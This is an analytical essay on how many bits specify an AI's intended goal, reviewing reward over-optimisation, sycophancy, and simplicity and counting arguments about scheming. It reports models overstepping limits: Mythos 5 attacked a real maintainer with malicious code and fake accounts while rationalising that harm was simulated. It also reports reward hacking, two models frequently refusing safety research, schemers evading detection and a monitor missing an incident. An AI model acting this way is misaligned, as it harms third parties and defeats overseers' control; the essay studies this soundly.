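The elephant argument and Yudkowsky's thesis concern *K*(*G*), for which the evidence gives an upper bound of about a gigabyte at best and no useful lower bound. Developers who want to know how much they must write down need *K*(*G* | *M*). It is probably small for the conduct the experiments measured, but it can differ between base models with different inherited values, because the same pointer may pick out a different goal in each.

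Alice's complaint is about *S*ₜ. The process and its data together describe the goal, so

*K*(*G* | *M*) ≤ *S*ₜ(*G* | *M*) + *K*(*T*) + a small constant.

An efficient training run therefore sets an upper bound on the size of the pointer. We can infer little about the pointer's size from an inefficient run, because *S*ₜ can be far larger than the pointer, or infinite if no dataset would make the training process produce the goal. In the DeepMind experiment, changing only the training process cut the number of comparisons tenfold.

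## What preference data leave undecided

A short pointer is useful only if it picks out the intended goal, but preference data can fit a substitute goal equally well. The cheese conversations, for example, were consistent with two different values.

### Being right and seeming right

Suppose developers want an assistant to be right, but training could also produce one that tries to seem right to an ordinary rater. The two goals favour the same response on 98 per cent of prompts, so only comparisons on the other 2 per cent can distinguish them. If an expert with an answer key supplies the labels, one comparison from that 2 per cent is enough to show which goal is intended. The chance that *n* randomly chosen comparisons include no such comparison is 0.98^*n*, which is 36 per cent for 50 comparisons, 5 per cent for 149 and 1 per cent for 228. If the labels were right only 84 per cent of the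 time, the average number of comparisons needed would rise from 50 to about 140, and the answer would still be uncertain, with odds of about 28 to 1 that it was correct.

Reliable labels can also rule out many substitutes at once. If a million candidate goals each disagree with the intended one on 2 per cent of prompts, about 830 random comparisons have a 95 per cent chance of eliminating them all. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 34 comparisons. Rarer disagreements need many more. Detecting a single substitute that differs on one prompt in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons for the same confidence, nearly as many as the ranked prompts used for InstructGPT.

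If ordinary raters supply the labels, they choose the response that seems right on each of the 2 per cent of prompts where the goals differ. They would do so whether the developers wanted right answers or only convincing ones, so the label is equally probable under either goal and provides zero bits of information about which one the developers intended. A million comparisons would include about 20,000 from these prompts and still provide no information about the intended goal.

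A standard reward model favours the substitute over the intended goal, rather than staying undecided, because it treats the labels as correct. The substitute predicts all of the labels, while the intended goal predicts only 98 per cent of them. Collecting more comparisons would strengthen the evidence for the substitute, and choosing the prompts more cleverly wouldn't help unless somebody could recognise the right answers.

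### What happens under hard optimisation

A reward model that goes wrong only on rare responses can still do harm, because training makes those responses more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. Before optimisation, the assistant writes the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious score, and the third response's spurious score is high enough to give it the highest reward.

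If the spurious score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. When the original assistant writes two different responses, this reward still ranks the better one higher 92 per cent of the time. RLHF then multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means harder optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to one.

| λ | Share of the worst response | Average true quality |
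|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the second response with the first. Harder optimisation replaces the first with the third, which the reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Getting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against the proxy and scored them with the gold model. With enough optimisation, the gold scores fell, whether they used reinforcement learning or generated many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

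For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at *d* = e^(α/β), so the peak always comes at about 37 per cent of that distance. The curve fits well, but it describes one reward model exploiting another's errors, and the gold model may share errors with the proxy that human raters would notice. The experiments also don't say how many more comparisons would postpone the peak by a given amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset without finding an explicit law for it.

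The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons. Gao's curve fitted those results too, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much.

The same gap appears in newer experiments with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters to satisfy written lists of criteria and tested them on questions unlike those in training. On a hard set of health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gold score averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, only three points below its peak. On science questions, the gold score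 fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5.

Training on a proxy reward can fail to improve true quality even at the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with a proxy that rewarded surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The researchers deliberately built the proxy from surface features, so the result shows what can happen once a reward is wrong, but not how often human comparisons produce such a reward.

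Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model can withstand optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that accuracy among the highest-scoring responses matters most. If the reward model misjudges those responses, the assistant can look fine after mild optimisation and then collapse as optimisation continues. As a remedy, the paper uses a language model to compare pairs of top-scoring responses, write down what distinguishes them and add those distinctions to the scoring criteria. In the three-response example, one reliable comparison between the first and third responses would expose the error, but random sampling from the original assistant produces that pair only about 2 per cent of the time.

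### Unintended features and sycophancy

Researchers can look for substitutes inside a reward model before anyone optimises against it. *SEAL* (2024) does this for a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The study marks each text as having or lacking certain features and then fits an equation of the form

score ≈ β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same. Some are "target" features, which the developers want the model to reward, and others are "spoiler" features, which it has picked up by accident. If an apologetic tone added half a point, for example, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that an apologetic response beats an otherwise equal one 62 per cent of the time.

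The study's results suggest that training made the reward model more sensitive to target features, so the labels carried some information about what the developers wanted. The method can find only the spoilers that someone has listed, and it assumes that their effects are additive. In Kirin's experiment, the unintended feature was the order of the replies, which is not a property of either reply.

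Response length is a common confounder in preference data. The 2024 study of direct training found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because models could still rely on other substitutes for the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that wordiness, fabricated reasoning and sycophancy jointly widen the gap between proxy and true reward.

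Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is close to the toy case because an answer that agrees with the rater usually seems right to that rater. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic models are. A model whose only goal was accuracy should answer a factual question the same way whether or not the user hints at a preferred answer. But this finding doesn't identify the cause of sycophancy. Human conversation is full of polite agreement, so a model could learn sycophancy in pretraining, and preference data might only fail to remove it.

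### Raters who misread what the model did

If developers knew how raters go wrong, they could correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this correction succeeds. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the learner's model of the raters includes their mistaken belief that the hand was holding the ball, the learner can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

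In their model, a rater cares about several features and gives each a weight *R*ᵢ. The AI's behaviour has each feature to some true degree λᵢ, but the rater believes that it has the feature to degree εᵢ. So

true value = Σ λᵢ*R*ᵢ,

feedback = Σ εᵢ*R*ᵢ.

The learner has to infer the weights from the feedback. Ambiguity remains if a change to the weights could alter the true value of some behaviour but leave all the feedback the same.

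In their clearest example, a rater scores four blocks of code. The table shows how strongly the rater believes that each feature is present.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block D contains a security vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice, so the first column is all zeros. The feedback therefore fits any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one that would reward the AI for writing them. A learner given the rater's actual beliefs can identify this lack of evidence. But if the other three blocks are read correctly, a learner that assumes the rater was right about block D too will conclude that vulnerabilities make no difference.

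A fifth block removes the ambiguity if it has a vulnerability that the rater notices and otherwise looks like D. Subtracting D's score from the new block's score then gives the exact weight on vulnerabilities, even though the rater still misreads D. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that the AI's behaviour can have is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed they saw.

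Five scores are enough only for a learner that already knows the list of features and the rater's beliefs about every block. The theorem also assumes exact numerical feedback. Lang and Forré relax the need for prior knowledge by allowing an approximate description of the rater, provided that it can represent everything the true description can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that large pretrained models could supply this description. They offer proofs and worked examples but no experiments, so it remains unclear how well this would work with real raters.

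The toy case is harder than the code example. Suppose "is right" and "seems right" are two separate features, and the rater always believes that an answer has both or neither. The rater would give the same feedback if all the weight they put on one feature moved to the other, so knowing their beliefs isn't enough to tell which feature they value. The learner also needs an assumption about what people value, for example that they care about whether an answer is true and not about how it appears.

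### Separating goals from mistakes

To learn what someone wants from what they do, an observer has to separate the person's goal from their way of pursuing it. A chess player who makes a losing move may have wanted to win and blundered, or wanted to lose and chosen well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate the two without further assumptions.

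A person's goal can be modelled as a reward function *R*, and their way of pursuing it as a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer knows the person's behaviour π perfectly and looks for pairs of planner and reward function that satisfy *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces π. More observation can't narrow down the reward function, since the observer can already predict everything the person does.

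One might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. But any pair that produces π is also a description of π, so no pair can be much shorter than π's own description length. Three absurd pairs come within a small constant of that limit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions in π, and always does what they want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

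A realistic account of someone's aims and biases has to include more detail than any of these, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to take more bits. Even if an observer somehow excluded the absurd pairs, (−*p*, −*R*) would still predict the same behaviour as the realistic pair (*p*, *R*). In the reversed pair, the person has the opposite goals but systematically acts against them. Reversing both signs adds only a few bits to the program.

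The result that any goal fits is exact, but the claims about simplicity are less formal because they depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Both apply to an observer who assumes nothing about how people pursue their goals, and neither predicts how often a trained network will learn the wrong goal.

Comparisons are behaviour too, but the Bradley–Terry formula used in preference learning assumes that people choose the better response more often than the worse one. This one-line assumption rules out the twin with reversed goals. It doesn't help with mistakes that people make consistently, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that such mistakes can distort the results of methods that treat errors as random. In the toy case, raters consistently prefer the convincing wrong answer, so the formula gives it the higher score.

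They propose adding simple "normative" assumptions about what people want or how they err, which observation alone can't establish. They are fairly optimistic that such assumptions exist, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. If people share the assumptions, human writing probably contains them, and a pretrained model may have learned them. An observer with no assumptions learns nothing from "I pressed the wrong button", but a reader who takes it at face value learns both what the writer wanted and what went wrong. So only a few bits could be missing. But the training process has to use those assumptions when it learns from the labels, and a standard reward model has no explicit step for checking whether the rater made a mistake.

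### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model may also have the right concept and fail to act on it. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI, no real-world harm resulted.

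Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to sixteen statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it direct questions about the attack.

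After about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all sixteen additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With only 25 runs, the true rate in that last condition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

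Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

So a model can apply the concept of harm correctly when answering a question without acting on it during a long task. Barnett's evidence that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones concerned the first ability, while Yudkowsky's objection concerned the second. In this case, deployed models showed the first but not the second. A few bits of prompt were enough to make them use the concept in an answer, but training hadn't connected it firmly enough to what they did when an attack looked like the way to finish their task.

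The model may have attacked without considering the harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. As it went on with the task, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. It often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen such invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions allowed them to complete the task, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

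The goals "avoid harming people" and "avoid actions you have described to yourself as harming people" would fit most training data equally well. A model with the second goal can satisfy it by describing its actions to itself differently. This explanation doesn't require the model to be scheming, and the researchers think Mythos 5 was more likely trying to complete its assigned task than acting on some other motive.

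The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, two to five times each, to measure how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in the models' reasoning when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
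|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. A model that stops because it can't create an email account might attack when creating one is easy, so counting only attacks doesn't distinguish the two models. Written reasoning helps, but it comes from the model under investigation and may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The study covers only cybersecurity tasks, in which attacking something is part of the assignment.

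### Whether more capable models follow intent better

Optimists reply that the substitutes matter less as models improve. A more capable model better understands what people mean, and developers can use it to help raters spot errors, which shrinks the share of prompts where the answer that seems right isn't the right one. There is evidence of improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models tended to score higher on beneficial traits, and the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often.

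Other tests also revealed little serious misconduct. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants on safety research, although two of them frequently refused the work (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). After three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched for more and found a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests and training runs and found nothing else as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

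The scan shows that such incidents are rare in absolute terms, but it doesn't show how often models misbehave when they have the chance. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough signs of internet access. An automated reviewer can also miss an attack when the attacking model's reasoning makes it sound legitimate. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed one of those four incidents, the one involving Mythos 5.

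Conduct doesn't simply improve with capability either. The attack rate rose from 8 per cent in Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent in Mythos 5, and from zero in GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent in GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its output described the tool results as fabricated. Capability alone doesn't explain why the rate fell in later Anthropic models.

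Better training might explain the later models' results, or those models might have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put its true rate below about 1 per cent, but only for situations like these, in which a model may suspect that someone is checking its conduct.

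## What the estimates imply for the simplicity argument about scheming

The simplicity argument compares an aligned model with a schemer that behaves the same way in training, so it depends on the difference between their description lengths. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger splits a model's description into three parts:

total complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

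The optimisation procedure is the machinery that searches for ways to achieve the goal. Hubinger assumes that the aligned model and the schemer share the same world model and optimisation procedure, so those parts cancel, leaving only the goals. The description of a goal can refer to anything in the shared parts, *M*, so the difference is

Δ = *K*(*G* | *M*) − *K*(*S* | *M*),

where *G* is the intended goal and *S* is the simplest goal that would motivate scheming.

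The pointer reply may be correct that a few thousand bits of preference data don't measure the whole concept of honesty, but it gives limited support to the simplicity argument because both terms are conditional. A schemer also has to know what honesty is to imitate an honest model. If the concept takes 50 megabytes, both models contain those 50 megabytes, and only the length of the pointer affects the comparison.

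Some pessimists argue that "good" is a smaller target than "smart". They think the core of intelligence is a short program that searches for the highest-scoring action and takes it, whereas a person's values are many conflicting drives that would take more than a few pages to describe. That may well be true of *K*(*G*). But a schemer is smart too, so intelligence cancels out of the comparison between a schemer and an aligned model, along with the optimisation procedure. The simplicity argument therefore depends on whether a model that already understands goodness needs many more bits to aim at it than to aim at something else.

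Hubinger thinks it does, and explains why with Buck Shlegeris's analogy about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. A network like Jesus contains a full description of the intended goal, and one like Luther contains a pointer to it. A network like Pascal is a schemer, with some long-term goal of its own.

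According to Hubinger, Luther's pointer gets longer as the intended goal gets more complex, because it has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training tests. A duckling can find its mother with the short rule "follow the first thing you see", but the rule fails if the first thing it sees is a person. Pascal's goal can stay the same length however complex the intended goal is, because any long-term goal will do.

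### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, tries to put numbers on the schemer's advantage. The first estimate supposes that the goal has to contain its own copy of the concept it aims at. Carlsmith assumes that a trillion-parameter model spends no more than 1 per cent of its parameters on concepts of roughly honesty's complexity, and that it has learned 10,000 or more of them. Honesty then takes at most about

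10¹² × 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁶ parameters.

If the schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. The calculation gives an average, so an unusually complex concept could take more parameters, but Carlsmith still calls the estimate quite conservative.

The second estimate drops the extra copy and counts only the pointer. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) that could serve as goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient labeling needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a roughly average pointer and each bit takes one parameter, pointing to it takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the schemer's goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

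A complex concept might not need a longer pointer than a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, the instruction "go for that" may be equally short for either. The pointers would differ in length if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered list with the simplest first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, writing down the numbers would take about 4 and 17 bits.

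Carlsmith considers this the best way to run the simplicity argument, though he has little trust in the picture of a list. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634 on the list and one of the first 100 concepts would motivate scheming. Specifying the schemer's goal then takes at least seven fewer bits. The positions are invented, but they show how small the difference could be.

### From bits to odds

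Under a simplicity prior, the schemer's advantage depends on how many bits it saves, however large the rest of the model is. Saving fifty bits multiplies the odds in its favour by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and even the seven bits in the list example multiply them by more than 100. Carlsmith's estimate of fifty parameters out of a trillion can therefore seem reassuring or alarming, depending on how training weighs simplicity.

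Carlsmith describes two ways training might favour simple models. In the one he finds more convincing, a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which improves performance. But freeing fifty parameters out of a trillion would help very little, and chance differences between training runs would probably matter more.

The other possibility is that networks lean towards simple functions before training even begins. Mingard and colleagues found evidence that networks with random parameters are more likely to compute simple functions, and that training finds particular functions about as often as random sampling would. A theoretical result called the Levin bound has the same form as a simplicity prior:

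P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*f*) + *c*),

where P(*f*) is the probability that random parameters compute the function *f*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *f*. The ceiling on the probability halves with each extra bit, but a simple function can still be far less likely than its ceiling allows. Carlsmith also suspects that the bound says little about networks in particular, because for any distribution one can devise a code that gives likely functions short descriptions. He finds the experiments more informative.

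The strength of the bias could lie anywhere between these two cases. Suppose each extra bit multiplies a model's weight by 2^−*s*, so that *s* = 1 is the simplicity prior and *s* = 0 is no bias. The table shows the resulting odds in favour of the schemer.

| Extra bits in the intended goal | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
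| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ to 1 | 10³⁰ to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Nobody has measured *s* for goals. With a weak enough bias, Carlsmith's 50 bits hardly matter, but with a full simplicity prior they would outweigh almost any other consideration.

The number of extra bits is just as uncertain. The measured program lengths, label lists and constitutions mostly run to thousands of bits or more, but they are only upper limits on *K*(*G* | *M*). An upper limit of 1,000 bits is consistent with a true length of 20 bits or 900. Nobody has measured the length of the schemer's goal either. If it were 15 bits, a simplicity prior would favor it over a 20-bit intended goal by 32 to 1, and over a 900-bit one by about 10²⁶⁶ to 1.

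Differences this small also depend on the language used to describe the goals. In English, "follow instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly" is 12 characters longer than "make as much hydrogen as possible, forever". At one bit per character, that would favour the hydrogen goal by about 4,000 to 1. But the intended goal could also be written as "be good", which is shorter than either. Networks don't encode goals in English, and nobody knows which goals are short in the encoding they do use.

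Hubinger also leaves the size of the difference open, describing developers as some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a modest change such as combining several models might be enough if the number is ten, but developers may have to redesign training if it is 10,000. The lowest strict upper limits for general assistants, from Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations and the DeepMind experiment, are around 20,000 bits. These limits are too high to rule out a 10,000-bit difference, although much shorter pointers seem likely.

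### Why more comparisons may not help

Optimists sometimes argue that simple values make scheming unlikely. If a few lines of code can specify human values, an aligned model and a schemer might differ by at most 1,000 bits, and they conclude that a little data would be enough to tell training which one to produce. They may be right about the size of the difference, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Bayes' rule gives

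odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | schemer) / P(data | aligned model).

If both models would give the preferred response to every prompt, the fraction equals one, so even a million such comparisons don't change the odds. The same was true of the substitute goals that ordinary raters couldn't distinguish from the intended one. Expert labels can expose a model that only tries to seem right, but a schemer that knows the expert's answer will give that answer too.

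Data do count against a schemer that sometimes reveals itself. If it does so on a fraction ε of prompts, its chance of getting through *n* prompts without detection is (1 − ε)^*n*. Cancelling a 50-bit simplicity advantage would take about 35,000 prompts without detection if the schemer reveals itself once per thousand prompts, and about 35 million if it does so once per million.

Developers can try to provoke slips by giving the model a fake opportunity to seize power. Hubinger expects this to catch some early schemers and thinks developers should try it because real examples would be worth studying. But he doubts that training on the results would solve the problem. The model could lose its hidden goal, or it could keep the goal and become more careful about when to act on it. The second change is probably smaller, so training could lower ε without changing the goal.

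The optimists' argument is more convincing as a claim about the starting odds. If the difference is only a few bits and the bias towards simplicity is weak, some other feature of training could easily outweigh simplicity, such as how prominent a goal is in training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. If the bias were strong, a model trained to collect gold coins should adopt that goal even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. If models more easily adopt goals that feature in their training, that helps explain why a schemer might pursue gold, but it also makes a model more likely to adopt the intended goal.

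A very strong bias toward simplicity also gives a model less reason to scheme. A model that plays along in training to protect its goal has to expect the goal to survive. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, playing along won't protect a goal that could be simpler.

A good world model can also make several unintended goals about as simple as the intended one. Sam Marks gives an example in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If people press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with a response, "the human was happy" and "the button was pressed" fit the data equally well, and Marks thinks they would be similarly simple for a model that represents both. A short pointer to the intended goal keeps that goal from being at a disadvantage for its complexity, but simplicity still doesn't favor it over the goal of getting the button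 pressed.

### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They mainly argue against the related argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals can motivate scheming and few are acceptable. They reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn to add.

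Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that sees 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit inputs. An enormous number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems, and almost all of them give wrong answers to the rest. Yet trained networks learn to add new numbers. They conclude that one can't predict what training will produce by counting the possible functions.

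In the comments, Hubinger answers that the example counts functions when it should count programs. Writing out an arbitrary function of this kind takes about 179 megabytes, whereas addition takes a few lines of code, so a simplicity prior strongly favours addition. Hubinger also sees the success of neural networks as a reason to worry, because scheming could be another simple strategy that fits a lot of data.

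His version of the counting argument doesn't need any schemer's goal to be simpler than the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal takes *a* bits, and a schemer's goal takes *l* bits to say that it is long-term and *b* more to say what it is. There are 2^*b* such goals, each with weight 2^−(*l* + *b*), so their combined weight is

2^*b* × 2^−(*l* + *b*) = 2^−*l*.

With *a* = 50, *l* = 10 and *b* = 60, each schemer's goal is about a million times less likely than the intended goal, but together they are about 10¹² times more likely. Under this prior, finding that honesty is as easy to point to as any one schemer's goal would not defeat the argument. The result depends on *l* being smaller than *a*, and Hubinger accepts that people could dispute this. It also assumes that practically every way of filling in the *b* bits gives a goal worth scheming for.

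Belrose replies that this reasoning about idealised computers has little to do with neural networks. Hubinger's answer defends the argument against the addition example, but it doesn't show that networks follow such a prior closely enough for differences of tens of bits to matter. Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" often just means "likely". If it does, one can't use an intuition that a goal is simple as evidence that training will produce it.

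They think what researchers know about networks is evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also prefer functions whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when a subtle cue suggests that it could escape. The first point is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can spread a long argument over many tokens. Carlsmith responds that good evidence of a bias against schemers, if it exists, matters far more than whether counting arguments are sound in principle.

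### Whether a network has a goal slot

The subtraction at the start assumes that a model keeps its goal in a separate place, where training could swap one goal for another and leave everything else unchanged. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly, but thinks his conclusions will still hold. Belrose and Pope think the assumption is a mistake. They argue that a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its current goal never uses, so training should favour more specialised machinery. They expect networks to learn many habits that different contexts trigger. It may still be useful to describe such a network as pursuing a goal, but *K*(*G* | *M*) would not be the length of any particular part of it.

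Even if a system contains an explicit objective, that objective may not govern its behaviour in the way the argument requires. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the language model suggests enough plans, the system might choose one in which staff keep cleaning the room and never operate. The classifier would not give a high score to a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because blackmail doesn't look like the safe plans it was trained on. Searching harder for a high score exploits the classifier's errors without producing a schemer.

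Carlsmith replies that explicit goals clearly explain some behaviour. A person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will help. If AI systems become as strategic as people, he thinks they will have goals in a strong enough sense for scheming to be possible. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if their goals are only a loose summary of their habits.

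The behavior of current models gives some support to Belrose and Pope's view. Mythos 5 continued with an attack that it said would harm a real person, which is hard to explain if a model has a single goal stored in one slot. But this behavior doesn't show how a model trained for much longer on strategic tasks would work.

If goals and planning machinery are not cleanly separated, the machinery may not cancel out of the comparison. Hubinger argues that a schemer needs no extra machinery, since any good planner can work out that playing along serves a long-term goal. Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's extra reasoning does take up more parameters, and he considers this more important than the simplicity of the goal. If the extra reasoning took as few as 50 bits, it would offset all of his second estimate.

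### Knowledge that a model works out as it runs

The pointer reading also assumes that the world model already contains the intended goal. Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, built an objection to Hubinger on this assumption. A schemer needs some way to identify the intended goal so that it can give its developers what they want. An aligned model could identify the goal the same way and want it for its own sake. The two models' goals would then be about equally complex.

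Hubinger replied that the schemer can work out what its developers want each time it runs, so its parameters don't need to contain a pointer to the intended goal. An aligned model can't work out its goal this way, because the goal has to be there before it can guide any reasoning. Kirk suggested that "do what the training process rewards" might be a short enough goal. But this could mean several things, such as what the developers intended, what they said, or the number in a computer's memory, and Hubinger thinks that choosing the right one takes more bits.

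After talking to Hubinger, Kirk agreed with him about the case where simplicity is the only bias and all training runs reach the same solution. In that case, the world model might be as simple as a set of physical laws, from which the model works out everything else as it runs. Such a world model would contain no stored concept of honesty to point to, so an aligned model would have to specify the intended goal in full, while a schemer would need only a simple long-term goal.

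That seems a poor description of language models. They do far too little computation per token to derive human psychology from physics. They also learn from text in which people discuss honesty directly, and the experiments with short prompts and constitutions would be unlikely to work if networks hadn't stored the concept. Hubinger's reply matters more as a warning about the limiting case, where a strong enough preference for short programs could remove the stored concepts that make the intended goal easy to point to.

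A preference for fast models would make this kind of schemer less likely, but Hubinger doubts the effect would be large. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that could fit the training data performed worst on new data. Developers build larger models because the extra computation helps, and he expects them to keep moving towards simplicity and away from speed.

### The order in which a model learns

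The argument so far leaves out the path that training takes. If that path matters, a model can still end up with a goal that takes more bits if it learns that goal first. Hubinger describes a model that begins with rough substitutes for the intended goal. If training perfects these before the model understands that it is in training, the model has nothing to gain from deception, since it already does what training rewards. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal, because improving a fairly good substitute brings less and less benefit while the model still has a great deal to learn about the world.

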